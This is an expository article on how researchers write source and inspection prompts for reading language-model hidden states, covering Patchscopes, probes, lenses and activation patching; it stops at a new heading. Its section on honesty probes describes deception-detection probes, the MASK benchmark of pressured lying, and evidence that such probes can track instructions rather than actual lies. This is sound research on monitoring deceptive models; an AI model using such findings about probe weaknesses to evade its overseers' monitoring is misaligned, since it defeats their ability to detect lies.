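# Designing prompts for reading the internal representations of language models

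## What source prompts and inspection prompts are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To make the prediction, it computes many vectors of numbers, called hidden states, hidden representations or activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors hold. Two concurrent papers, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), described a way to use a language model for this. Researchers record a hidden state while a model processes one text, insert it into the processing of a second text, and read what the model writes next. The first text is the source prompt and the second is the inspection prompt. What researchers learn about the model depends on how they write both prompts.

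### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Photoperiodism" may become several tokens, the first of them "photo". The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an updated vector, called a hidden state, for every token, so a 40-layer model computes 40 hidden states per token after the embedding.

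A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the second part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. If $h^{\ell}$ stands for the hidden states of all tokens after layer $\ell$, then, in the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

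$$\tilde h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \tilde h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde h^{\ell}).$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

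Most of this research uses decoder-only transformers, in which attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$. The embedding at position $i$ depends only on the token there, and each layer can add information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. A token's hidden state at every layer therefore depends only on the text up to and including that token.

In the text "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at "Diana" is the same vector it would be if the text went on to describe the Roman goddess instead. The state at "Wales" is the first that can combine the whole name, so researchers who study a name usually read the state at its last token. Likewise, a question that comes after a passage cannot change the states within the passage.

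### Three ways to read a hidden state

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the state at "Spain" holds information about the country's largest city. She could train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state $h$ and predicts the property:

$$\hat y = g(W h + b).$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To train the probe, she needs labelled examples, here a list of countries with their largest cities, and the probe can choose only among the cities on that list. If it does well on countries that were not in the training examples, the information can be decoded from the state, but the model does not necessarily use it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property.

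The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no training. The researcher takes a state from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last:

$$\mathrm{logits}^{\ell} = W_U h^{\ell}.$$

The highest-scoring tokens in the logit lens are those the model would predict if it stopped at the layer being read. Intermediate layers may arrange information quite differently from the last one, and in early layers the lens's output is often unintelligible. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer. Both lenses rank single tokens and mainly estimate the model's next token, so they may miss information the model represents but is not about to output, such as the name of the largest city in Spain.

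Patching means replacing a hidden state in one run of a model with a state from another run. Researchers had already used it to find the layers and positions on which a given output depends. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead chose the text for the receiving run so that the model's continuation would put the content of the inserted state into words. This takes no labelled data, and the answer can be any text the model can write. But ordinary language models are not trained with states inserted from other runs, and Barez and colleagues point out that putting a state into words can distort or lose part of its content.

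A probe or a lens requires a source prompt only. Patching is what brings in the inspection prompt.

### The definition of a patch

Ghandeharioun and colleagues use nine symbols to describe a patch. Four of them, $(S, i, M, \ell)$, specify the state to read, which is a single vector, $h_i^{\ell}$. These four symbols stand for the source prompt $S$, a token position $i$ in it, the model $M$ under study, and the source layer $\ell$.

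The other five, $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$, fix what happens to that vector. $T$ is the inspection prompt and $i^*$ the position of the placeholder, the token whose state the researcher will overwrite. $M^*$ is the reader, the model that runs the inspection prompt, and $\ell^*$ is the insertion layer. The mapping $f$ converts vectors of $M$ into vectors that fit $M^*$. If $\bar h$ denotes the hidden states of the inspection run, the patch is the replacement

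$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

The reader then computes its remaining layers as usual and generates text.

When the reader is the studied model itself, $f$ is usually the identity, so $f(h) = h$. Different models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers may represent different things. To read a smaller model with a larger one from the same family, Ghandeharioun and colleagues learned an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. A mapping can also help within one model. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), a trained $f$ transforms the state before insertion at the embedding layer. Some later methods depart from the definition and add the vector to the placeholder's own state. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025) with a reader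 they had trained to answer questions about hidden states.

The logit lens is also a patch, with $\ell^*$ set to the last layer and $f$ to the identity. The reader only multiplies the inserted vector by $W_U$. The wording of $T$ makes no difference here, because an inspection prompt affects the next token only through the layers that run after the insertion.

### From Spain to Madrid

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction by Google's PAIR (People + AI Research) team, illustrates the method with Spain and its largest city. The layer numbers below are arbitrary.

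| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Source prompt | "Spain" |
| $i$ | Position to read | The last token of "Spain" |
| $M$ | Studied model | Any decoder-only model |
| $\ell$ | Source layer | 10 |
| $T$ | Inspection prompt | "The largest city in x" |
| $i^*$ | Placeholder position | The token "x" |
| $f$ | Mapping | Identity |
| $M^*$ | Reader | The same model |
| $\ell^*$ | Insertion layer | 10 |

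1. The researcher runs the model on "Spain" and saves the vector at the last token after layer 10.
2. She applies $f$, which here leaves the vector as it is.
3. She starts a second run of the model, on "The largest city in x". Up to layer 10 this run is perfectly ordinary, and the vector at "x" is whatever the model computes for a stray letter in that sentence.
4. After layer 10 she overwrites the vector at "x" with the one from "Spain", and the model carries on from layer 11.
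5. In the remaining layers, attention at the position of "x" can draw on the states of "largest" and "city", because those words come earlier in the text. The model combines them with the inserted vector, predicts the next token and keeps generating.
6. She checks whether "Madrid" appears in the output.

The word "Spain" does not appear in the inspection prompt, so the reader can get it only from the inserted vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a range of facts and commonsense relations. They took their source prompts from Wikipedia text that mentioned the subject, and counted a patch as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one insertion layer. This rule is generous because it gives the method one try per layer.

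Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the answer "Madrid" shows that the reader can get from the state at "Spain" to the city, but not that the city was stored in the state. The state may have contained only the identity of the country, and the reader's later layers may have supplied the city, just as they would for anyone who typed "The largest city in Spain". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) adds that this extra information comes from the reader's own knowledge. If the reader and the studied model have learned different things, the answer may describe the reader's knowledge instead of the studied model's.

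### What each prompt decides

The source prompt determines what the model computes, and so what there is to find in its internal states. In an example from a Google Research post on *Patchscopes* (Caciularu and Ghandeharioun, 2024), the source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and the state at "It" is read after four layers. The inspection prompt contains a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and then a placeholder, so the natural continuation is to name whatever is in the placeholder's position. The model writes "Patchscopes", which suggests that by the fourth layer the state at "It" carries information about what the pronoun refers to. Without the first sentence, the text would contain no referent for "It", and no inspection prompt could recover one from the state.

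The inspection prompt determines which part of the state's content comes out, and in what form. If "The largest city in x" is replaced with "The official currency of x", the same vector from "Spain" should lead to the euro. Wording can matter just as much when the information sought is the same. Li and colleagues note that one can ask for a city's name with a question ("What is the name of the city?") or an unfinished sentence ("The name of the city is"), and that the choice can heavily influence the output.

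When a patch fails, the information may be missing from the state or the inspection prompt may be bad, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) includes an experiment that averages the hidden states of a scientific document in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and inserts the average into an inspection prompt. When the prompt presents the placeholder as a document and includes a question about its specific topic, the output describes the document as empty. The output does carry information about the topic if the prompt opens with "The following is a scientific abstract." and the model continues the text. Even with this prompt, the signal was weak, and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

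### What different papers call the two prompts

Terminology is inconsistent across papers, especially the word "target." Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target prompt" for the text that receives the state and "target model" for the model that reads it. Karvonen and colleagues use the same terms for the text the state comes from and the model under study, so "we varied the target prompt" would describe a different experiment in each paper.

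| Work | Source prompt | Inspection prompt | Studied model | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Source prompt | Target prompt | Source model | Target model |
| Chen and colleagues | Input prompt | Interpretation prompt | LLM | The same LLM |
| Li and colleagues | Input | Interpretation prompt | Target model | Verbalizer |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Target prompt | Oracle prompt | Target model | Activation Oracle |

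Hussein and colleagues use the term "inspection prompt", and Barez and colleagues also use "elicitation prompt". Terms for the studied model also vary in work on Activation Oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses "target model", while *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses "subject model".

The symbols are also inconsistent between papers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues put asterisks on the inspection side, so $\ell^*$ is the layer where the state is inserted. Chen and colleagues put them on the source side, so $\ell^*$ is the layer the state comes from, and $k$ is the insertion layer. Anyone copying a layer setting from one paper into another's code should check which layer the symbol refers to.

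### The open question of July 2024

The case studies in Hussein and colleagues' July 2024 introduction covered the names of people and places, attributes such as a country's currency, and factual questions that take two steps to answer. People also use language models for mathematical reasoning, classification, code completion and much else. Hussein and colleagues wrote that understanding how to create source or inspection prompts for inspecting the model's reasoning on such tasks would take significant research. They had some rules of thumb for choosing layers and positions, but no "generalizable heuristics or design guidelines" for the prompts.

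Ghandeharioun and colleagues guessed that guidelines might come from certain kinds of inspection prompt, which they expected to be useful across many tasks as intermediate tools for building more specialised prompts. Their two examples were the attribute prompt, such as "The largest city in x", and the description prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in the placeholder. They left to future work whether prompts made of examples or instructions are more effective.

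The Spain recipe does not carry over directly to tasks like multiplication or classification. The name "Spain" ends at a known token, and English has a common phrase for the relation between a country and its largest city. Halfway through a multiplication, it is not obvious which token's state would hold a carried digit, or which phrase containing "x" would get the model to output that digit. A classification may depend on the overall meaning of a paragraph, with no single word whose state could be read.

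Using trained readers still required trial and error. For their tests on models trained to keep a secret, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two inspection prompts by hand for each setting, compared them on a separate set of validation prompts, and reported the results of the better one.

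## Choosing source prompts: single texts and matched pairs

The simplest source prompt is a bare name, such as "Spain". Researchers also use ordinary sentences that contain the name, fixed phrases such as "Tell me about Spain", and instructions that make the model assess something it might otherwise ignore. The model computes different things for each kind of text, so a state from one may hold information that a state from another lacks. To test whether the model uses the information a state contains, researchers usually need a second text that differs from the first in one respect.

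### Names, sentences and fixed frames

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used bare names to study how a model identifies the entity a name refers to. They took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities. They ran Vicuna 13B on each name alone and read the state at the last token in the first ten layers. Because the text contained only the name, everything in the state came from the name and what the model learned about it in training. The descriptions they obtained from these states matched Wikipedia's much less closely for the obscure entities.

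In one study, the search for attributes such as a country's largest city used five Wikipedia sentences for each subject. Sentences are closer than isolated names to the text that models normally process, and context can show which Washington is meant. But the context has to come before the name, since later words do not affect the hidden state at the name.

In both experiments they read the last token of the name, assuming that the model has combined the whole name there. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name that token holds. They read the state at the last token of names in real sentences and trained a single prompt vector to make the same model write out the full name. Phi-2 reproduced about 64% of the names exactly from the state alone, and 93% when it also had the sentence. It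 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences from the state alone, so it does seem to handle names differently from arbitrary token sequences.

Names that are frequent in training data were recovered better than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. Exact match is a strict measure, since "New York City" counts as a failure if the text had "NYC". Still, a researcher who reads only the last token of a name, such as the "t" in Morand and colleagues' four-token example "Mandelbrot", should not assume that its state contains the whole name. Morand and colleagues got better results by averaging the states of all the name's tokens.

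The third option is to put every topic into the same frame. For *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. They read the state $h$ at layer 19, at the last token before the model's reply, and subtracted the mean state $\bar h$ for prompts of this form:

$$v_{\text{topic}} = h_{\text{topic}} - \bar h.$$

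The state at that token holds much information unrelated to the topic, such as that a user has asked for information and that a reply is about to start. This information is similar across topics, so the subtraction removes most of it. The prompt can describe the topic without naming it. For the prompt "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", the reader's descriptions all mentioned backpropagation or automatic differentiation, neither of which appears in the prompt.

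A fixed frame produces vectors that are easy to compare but all of one kind. Over 90% of the variance among these vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's hidden states. Hidden states from ordinary text may vary in many ways that these vectors don't.

These experiments used different models, items and readers, so comparing their success rates does not show which of the three kinds of source prompt works best. The choice depends more on the research question. A bare name is enough to find out what the model associates with it, but researchers need a sentence to find out what the model infers from context. The frame is most useful when a researcher wants thousands of comparable vectors, one per topic.

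### Putting the clue before the token to be read

Some source prompts never name the thing the researcher hopes to find. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* examines whether the model represents Plato on the way to that answer. Researchers call Plato the bridge entity because he connects the two facts that the prompt combines.

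No state before "Republic" can identify Plato, because until then the novel could be any novel. The researchers generated descriptions of the state at every token and every layer for 500 such questions. The bridge entity typically became readable only after the token that completes the clue. If they had read a fixed position, such as the fifth token, they would have found nothing in many of the prompts because of word order.

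Word order also affects how much computation the model can do after it reads the clue. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompts such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The clue, "Visual Basic Script", comes at the end, so the model has to work out Microsoft and then Microsoft's CEO at the last token, in a single pass through its layers. If the clue comes earlier in the sentence, the model can represent Microsoft at more token positions, which gives the researcher more places to read it.

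### Why researchers drop items the model gets wrong

If a model has never learned who wrote *The Republic*, a failure to read "Plato" from its internal states does not count as evidence against the reading method. Researchers therefore usually test the model first and keep only the items it answers correctly.

In their attribute experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues started with 33 factual and commonsense relations. They gave GPT-J the relation in plain words, as in "The largest city in Spain", and kept an item if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens. They then dropped relations with fewer than 15 samples, which left 12 relations.

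Filtering removes a much larger share of two-step questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 of them and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B knew both facts separately. They did not require the model to answer the combined question, because they wanted to repair cases where it failed to combine facts it knew. Unaided, it answered only about a fifth of the 46 correctly. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* kept only questions for which the model could name the bridge entity when asked and answer the two-step question immediately. This left 5,546 questions, 12% of the original dataset.

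Filtering makes failures easier to interpret, but it biases the results. The surviving items are probably about better-known things, which are easier to read, so success rates on them likely overstate how well a method would do on a random sample of facts. The filter also removes the model's mistakes, which an auditor may care about most. A method that finds "Plato" when the model correctly answers "Athens" might not find the wrong author that led it to answer "Sparta".

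A less obvious problem arises when the filter resembles the inspection prompt. GPT-J passed the filter by completing "The largest city in Spain", and the inspection prompt, "The largest city in x", has the same wording. The filter therefore selected countries for which the reader would complete the prompt correctly if it had the country's name. This is reasonable for testing whether the state identifies Spain, but it makes the method look better at recovering cities than it would on unfiltered countries.

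A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the intended intermediate step. The model may connect "The Republic" with "Athens" directly, without representing Plato. The two-step filter doesn't remove such items, so a reader that finds no representation of Plato may be right.

### Instructions that make the model compute a property

A model given a story about a lost dog may not compute how happy the story is. A researcher who wants to read that judgement from the model's representations can ask for it in the source prompt. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes two kinds of template for this, and later work on honesty probes has reused them.

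Their template for concepts puts a request before the text and an unfinished answer after it. For truthfulness, the prompt starts "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", continues with a question and an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". To turn such prompts into a measure of the concept, they follow these steps:

1. They put between 5 and 128 texts, or pairs of texts, into the template.
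2. They run the model on each and save the state at the last token, where the model is about to state the amount.
3. They subtract the states from each other in pairs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction $v$ along which the differences vary most.
4. They score a new text by putting it into the same template and taking the dot product $h^{\top} v$ of its state with that direction.

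The request matters. When Zou and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios without the template, accuracy at telling which scenario was better dropped greatly. The choice of texts seemed to matter less. With three sets of example texts for truthfulness, one with 50 examples and the others with only a handful, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on misleading questions ranged from 55.0% to 58.9%.

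But a state read after such a request shows what the model computes when asked, and is weaker evidence of what it computes during ordinary work. This limits the use of these templates for monitoring.

The choice of token also matters. The word "truthfulness" occurs twice in the template, but only the second occurrence can reflect the text's content, because the first comes before the text. Zou and colleagues compared readings at the concept word and at the last token, with and without a misleading hint about the answer in the prompt. On the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, the hint reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness". A plausible reason is that the model is about to answer at the last token, and the hint influences that answer. But for the 70-billion-parameter model on science questions,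 one of the three tokens of "truthfulness" did worse under the hint than the last token did.

The second template is for things a model does, such as lying. The researcher runs the same statement under two instructions, "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "a dishonest person", and reads the state at each token of the model's reply. Since the statement is the same, differences between the states should come from the instruction.

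Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a widely used deception probe on this idea. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers write a true statement into the model's reply, so that the model does not choose the words, and train the probe to predict whether the instruction was to be honest or deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe cannot learn whether the statement is true. In "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", they stop before the word that would make the statement true ("largest") or false ("smallest").

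Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance each factor explained.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

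The gap partly reflects how widely they varied each factor, since a factor with more extreme settings will explain more variance. They wrote 57 new instruction pairs, including some controls unrelated to deception, but tried only three layers on Gemma. Even so, replacing the default instruction will probably improve results more than tuning the layer.

The best wording depended on the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. On questions about known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the default instructions scored 0.374 and instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Over ten datasets, the default averaged 0.689 and the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797. They picked those pairs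 after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper bound. A single pair that they chose on held-out examples averaged 0.721.

### What an honesty probe actually learns

The label in this training data is the instruction, and a model can ignore an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) contains a formula for how far the two come apart. Suppose that both instructions are equally common and that the model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under the honest one and at rate $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the deceptive one. Then the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a fraction

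$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

of cases. If the model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 45% of the time when told to deceive, they agree in 70% of cases. If it always obeys, they agree in all cases, and no amount of this data can show which of the two the probe has learned.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* checked this with replies that made no claim, so the model could not be lying under either instruction. The probes still distinguished between the two instructions. On replies that the model wrote itself, in a game where it sometimes had reason to deceive, the probes did not rank actual lies consistently.

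In an early study, Zou and colleagues reported that their honesty direction was over 90% accurate on new examples, but this was its accuracy at identifying which instruction the model had received. They also tested the direction on stories where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. It responded more strongly to the dishonest ones, but it also responded to phrases in which the model only discussed whether a lie would raise suspicion.

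One alternative is to keep the instruction the same and change the reply. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes such a probe by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained it on truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation, 129,776 replies in total. The probe can't be detecting a difference in instructions, but the replies are worded differently, so it may learn something about the wording of lies. Another probe in the same comparison uses role-play scenarios instead of explicit instructions. This avoids the words "honest" and "deceptive", but the two groups still have different prompts.

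No single pair of prompts rules out every alternative explanation. A researcher can rule out more of them by training a probe on one kind of contrast and testing it on the other. If the probe works only where the instructions differ, it has probably learned to detect the instructions.

### Prompts that require an unstated concept

To test whether a reader can find an unstated concept, a source prompt has to leave that concept unnamed. If a question about Plato's birthplace names Plato, the reader may simply recover the word from the text. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) built a large set of source prompts that avoid this problem. One is an unfinished sentence about the boundary around "an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light", and the correct completion is "event horizon". To produce it, the model should first infer the black hole,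 which the text describes but does not name.

They worked backwards from the concept:

1. They chose two concepts of two to four tokens each, a relation that applies to both, and the answer for each.
2. They gave these to GPT-5.5 and asked for two prompts of the form "Fact: The [relation] of the [description] is".
3. They required that each description identify its concept in ordinary usage, without the concept's name, an alias or any part of the name that would give it away. The answer could not appear either.
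4. They removed malformed records, incomplete pairs and prompts that mentioned the concept or the answer, using automatic checks.
5. They read through the rest to make sure that the description led to the concept and the concept to the answer.

This produced 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 prompts. The researchers built and filtered the set without looking at hidden states or any reading method's scores, so they could not have favoured prompts on which their own method did well.

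The set cannot guarantee that a model represents the concept. The description "an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light" leads a human reader to black holes, but a model might go straight from "boundary", "gravity" and "light" to "event horizon". Gong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

They also tested how much the wording of the request matters. They took 759 pairs that fitted the form exactly and rewrote each prompt in three ways, keeping the description, relation and answer the same. All three versions ended by asking for only the answer. They then checked how often the first token of the unstated concept was among the ten highest-ranked tokens in a J-lens readout. The J-lens resembles the logit lens but accounts for the average effect of a state on the later layers.

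| Wording of the source prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the [relation] of the [description]?" | 42.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% |
| "Given the [description], provide its [relation]." | 52.2% | 67.3% | 18.5% |
| "From the description below, identify the [relation]." | 59.7% | 63.4% | 10.8% |

The best of the three rewordings for Llama is the worst for Gemma, and Qwen does poorly with all of them. The full method of Gong and colleagues completes the lens's tokens into whole concepts and ranks them. On Qwen, it placed the right concept in the top ten for 31.5% of the original fill-in prompts, but for only 0.3% to 4.2% of prompts with the rewordings. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the concept when the prompt asks for an answer in this way. If so, the rewording changed what the model computed, and a researcher who had tried only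 the question form would have concluded that the method fails on Qwen.

### Using pairs to test what a state does

Gong and colleagues pair their prompts so that each serves as a control for the other. If a method finds "black hole" both in the first prompt and in its partner, which describes something else, the method is not reading the model's internal state.

Pairs can also reveal differences that don't appear in a model's answers. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but the readout favoured the concept "contradiction between the statements" in the contradictory version and "youngest person" in the consistent one. Another pair used the same phrase sincerely in one context and sarcastically in the other. "Humour or irony" ranked third in the sarcastic context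 and 4,930th in the sincere one. These are selected examples, but a single text would have shown much less, because we couldn't have told whether third place was unusual for that phrase.

This evidence still only concerns what a state contains. To test what the model uses, Gong and colleagues removed one concept's direction from the state, added its partner's direction, and let the model continue. Because both prompts use the same relation, the researchers could predict which answer should appear. The partner's answer reached the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, compared with at most 5% for random directions of the same size.

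### An indirect-object sentence, step by step

Most causal tests with matched pairs replace a whole state, or the output of one part of a layer. The standard example is a sentence in which the model has to work out who receives something:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The next word should be "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object, and researchers call the task indirect object identification. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used sentences like this one to compare ways of building the second text. To make a matched pair, they replace the second mention of the subject with the other name:

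*When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*

Now the next word should be "John". The first sentence is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although there is nothing wrong with it. The test then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, she records the scores for both names.
3. In the patched run, she runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one state, or the output of one component, with the saved value from the clean run.

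If the patched run moves towards "Mary", then the patched component carries something that the model uses to choose between the names.

The two names must have the same number of tokens. If "Bartholomew" replaced "Mary" and the tokenizer split it into four tokens, every later word in the corrupted sentence would shift, and a state saved at "gave" might end up at a different word. Any effect could then come from the misalignment. Zhang and Nanda used single-token names.

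It also helps to work out where the two runs can differ. Both sentences are the same up to the comma, so in a decoder-only model the states up to that point are also the same. Patching the state at "store" would replace a vector with itself. The test can only find effects at the second name and later, so an effect of zero at "store" does not mean that the first half of the sentence has no influence on the output.

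To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a token before softmax. The difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}),$$

and the patching effect is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

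With made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | 13.0 | 16.0 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 15.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1.5 - (-3.0)}{3.0 - (-3.0)} = 0.75.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative value means the component pushed the model further towards "John".

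Unlike the probability of "Mary", the logit difference between the names does not change when a patch raises both logits equally. Such a patch would make "Mary" more probable, but it would show only that the component favours names in general. Probability can also make it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. "Mary" may already be improbable in the corrupted run, so a patch that lowers its probability further hardly changes the measurement.

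The formula also gives a practical reason to filter pairs. If the model does not clearly prefer "Mary" in the first sentence and "John" in the second, the denominator is close to zero, and small fluctuations produce very large measured effects. Both texts in a pair have to pass the filter, so filtering removes a larger share of pairs than of single texts.

Researchers build pairs for other tasks along the same lines, by changing one number in a sum or one name in a program.

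### Swapping a token or adding noise

Finding a partner text takes work because the replacement words must fit the sentence, have the right number of tokens and lead to a different answer that the researcher knows. Another method avoids this search by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, which obscures what the tokens were. The researcher then looks for states from the original run that restore the original answer when she patches them in.

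Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for another, using the same tasks. For facts, they collected 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken a peak of this kind as evidence that the model retrieves facts there. With swaps, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across group sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swaps.

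Zhang and Nanda also patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on 500 indirect-object sentences. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and can each bring in information from different tokens. Earlier work had already identified the heads that matter for this task, but they came nowhere near finding all of them with either method. When they measured the effect by probability, they found one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, with swaps and none with noise. They found one of the two "duplicate token" heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, with noise and none with swaps.

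Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because it produces vectors that did not occur in training. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from one attention head in the first layer. On normal sentences, this head helps by signalling that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. With noise, it appeared harmful on two of their three measures. The head reads the embeddings directly, where the noise is added, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps produced stronger peaks than noise did.

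Part of the disagreement may simply be that noise destroys information that the swap preserves. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous buildings in European capitals. After the swap, the model still has the information that the answer is a European capital, so a component that carries this information has nothing to restore. Noise removes both this information and the identity of the building. The two methods therefore measure different things, and the larger effect with noise may come partly from components that represent "landmark" but don't help the model choose Paris over Rome.

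Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because both texts are then ordinary inputs. The researcher has to decide what the partner should share with the original. For example, a researcher looking for where the model represents that the Eiffel Tower is a building should pair it with something that isn't a building.

### Circuits depend on the comparison text

The choice of partner prompt matters again when researchers move from single components to circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that is supposed to perform a task by itself. To test one, researchers disable (or "ablate") everything outside it and measure how closely the model's performance matches the original, which they call the circuit's faithfulness.

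Disabling, or "ablating", a component means replacing its output with, for example, zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation determines which task the circuit must perform.

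The sentence about Mary and John shows how this can happen. If the researcher replaces the outputs outside the circuit with their values on the swapped sentence, those outputs still carry the information that someone is giving something to someone and that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to supply which name. If she replaces them with zeros, the circuit has to supply all of that information. The same set of heads could therefore correctly pass the first test and correctly fail the second.

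The sentence frame can mislead in a similar way. In the example above, the right answer, "Mary", is also the first name in the sentence. If every clean prompt had this order, a head that always copies the first name would look as useful as one that identifies who receives the drink. Adding prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" distinguishes the two heads, because the right answer there is the second name.

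## The main kinds of inspection prompt

After saving a state from a source prompt, a researcher has to choose an inspection prompt to insert it into. Most handwritten inspection prompts fall into four kinds, which differ in how much the text constrains the answer before the state is inserted.

| Kind | Example | What the reader should write |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity prompt | "cat → cat; river → river; x" | The token in the placeholder's position |
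| Attribute prompt | "The largest city in x" | One property |
| Description prompt | "Syria: Country in the Middle East, ..., x" | A short description |
| Question prompt | "x Please repeat the previous message" | An answer in free text |

### Token identity prompts

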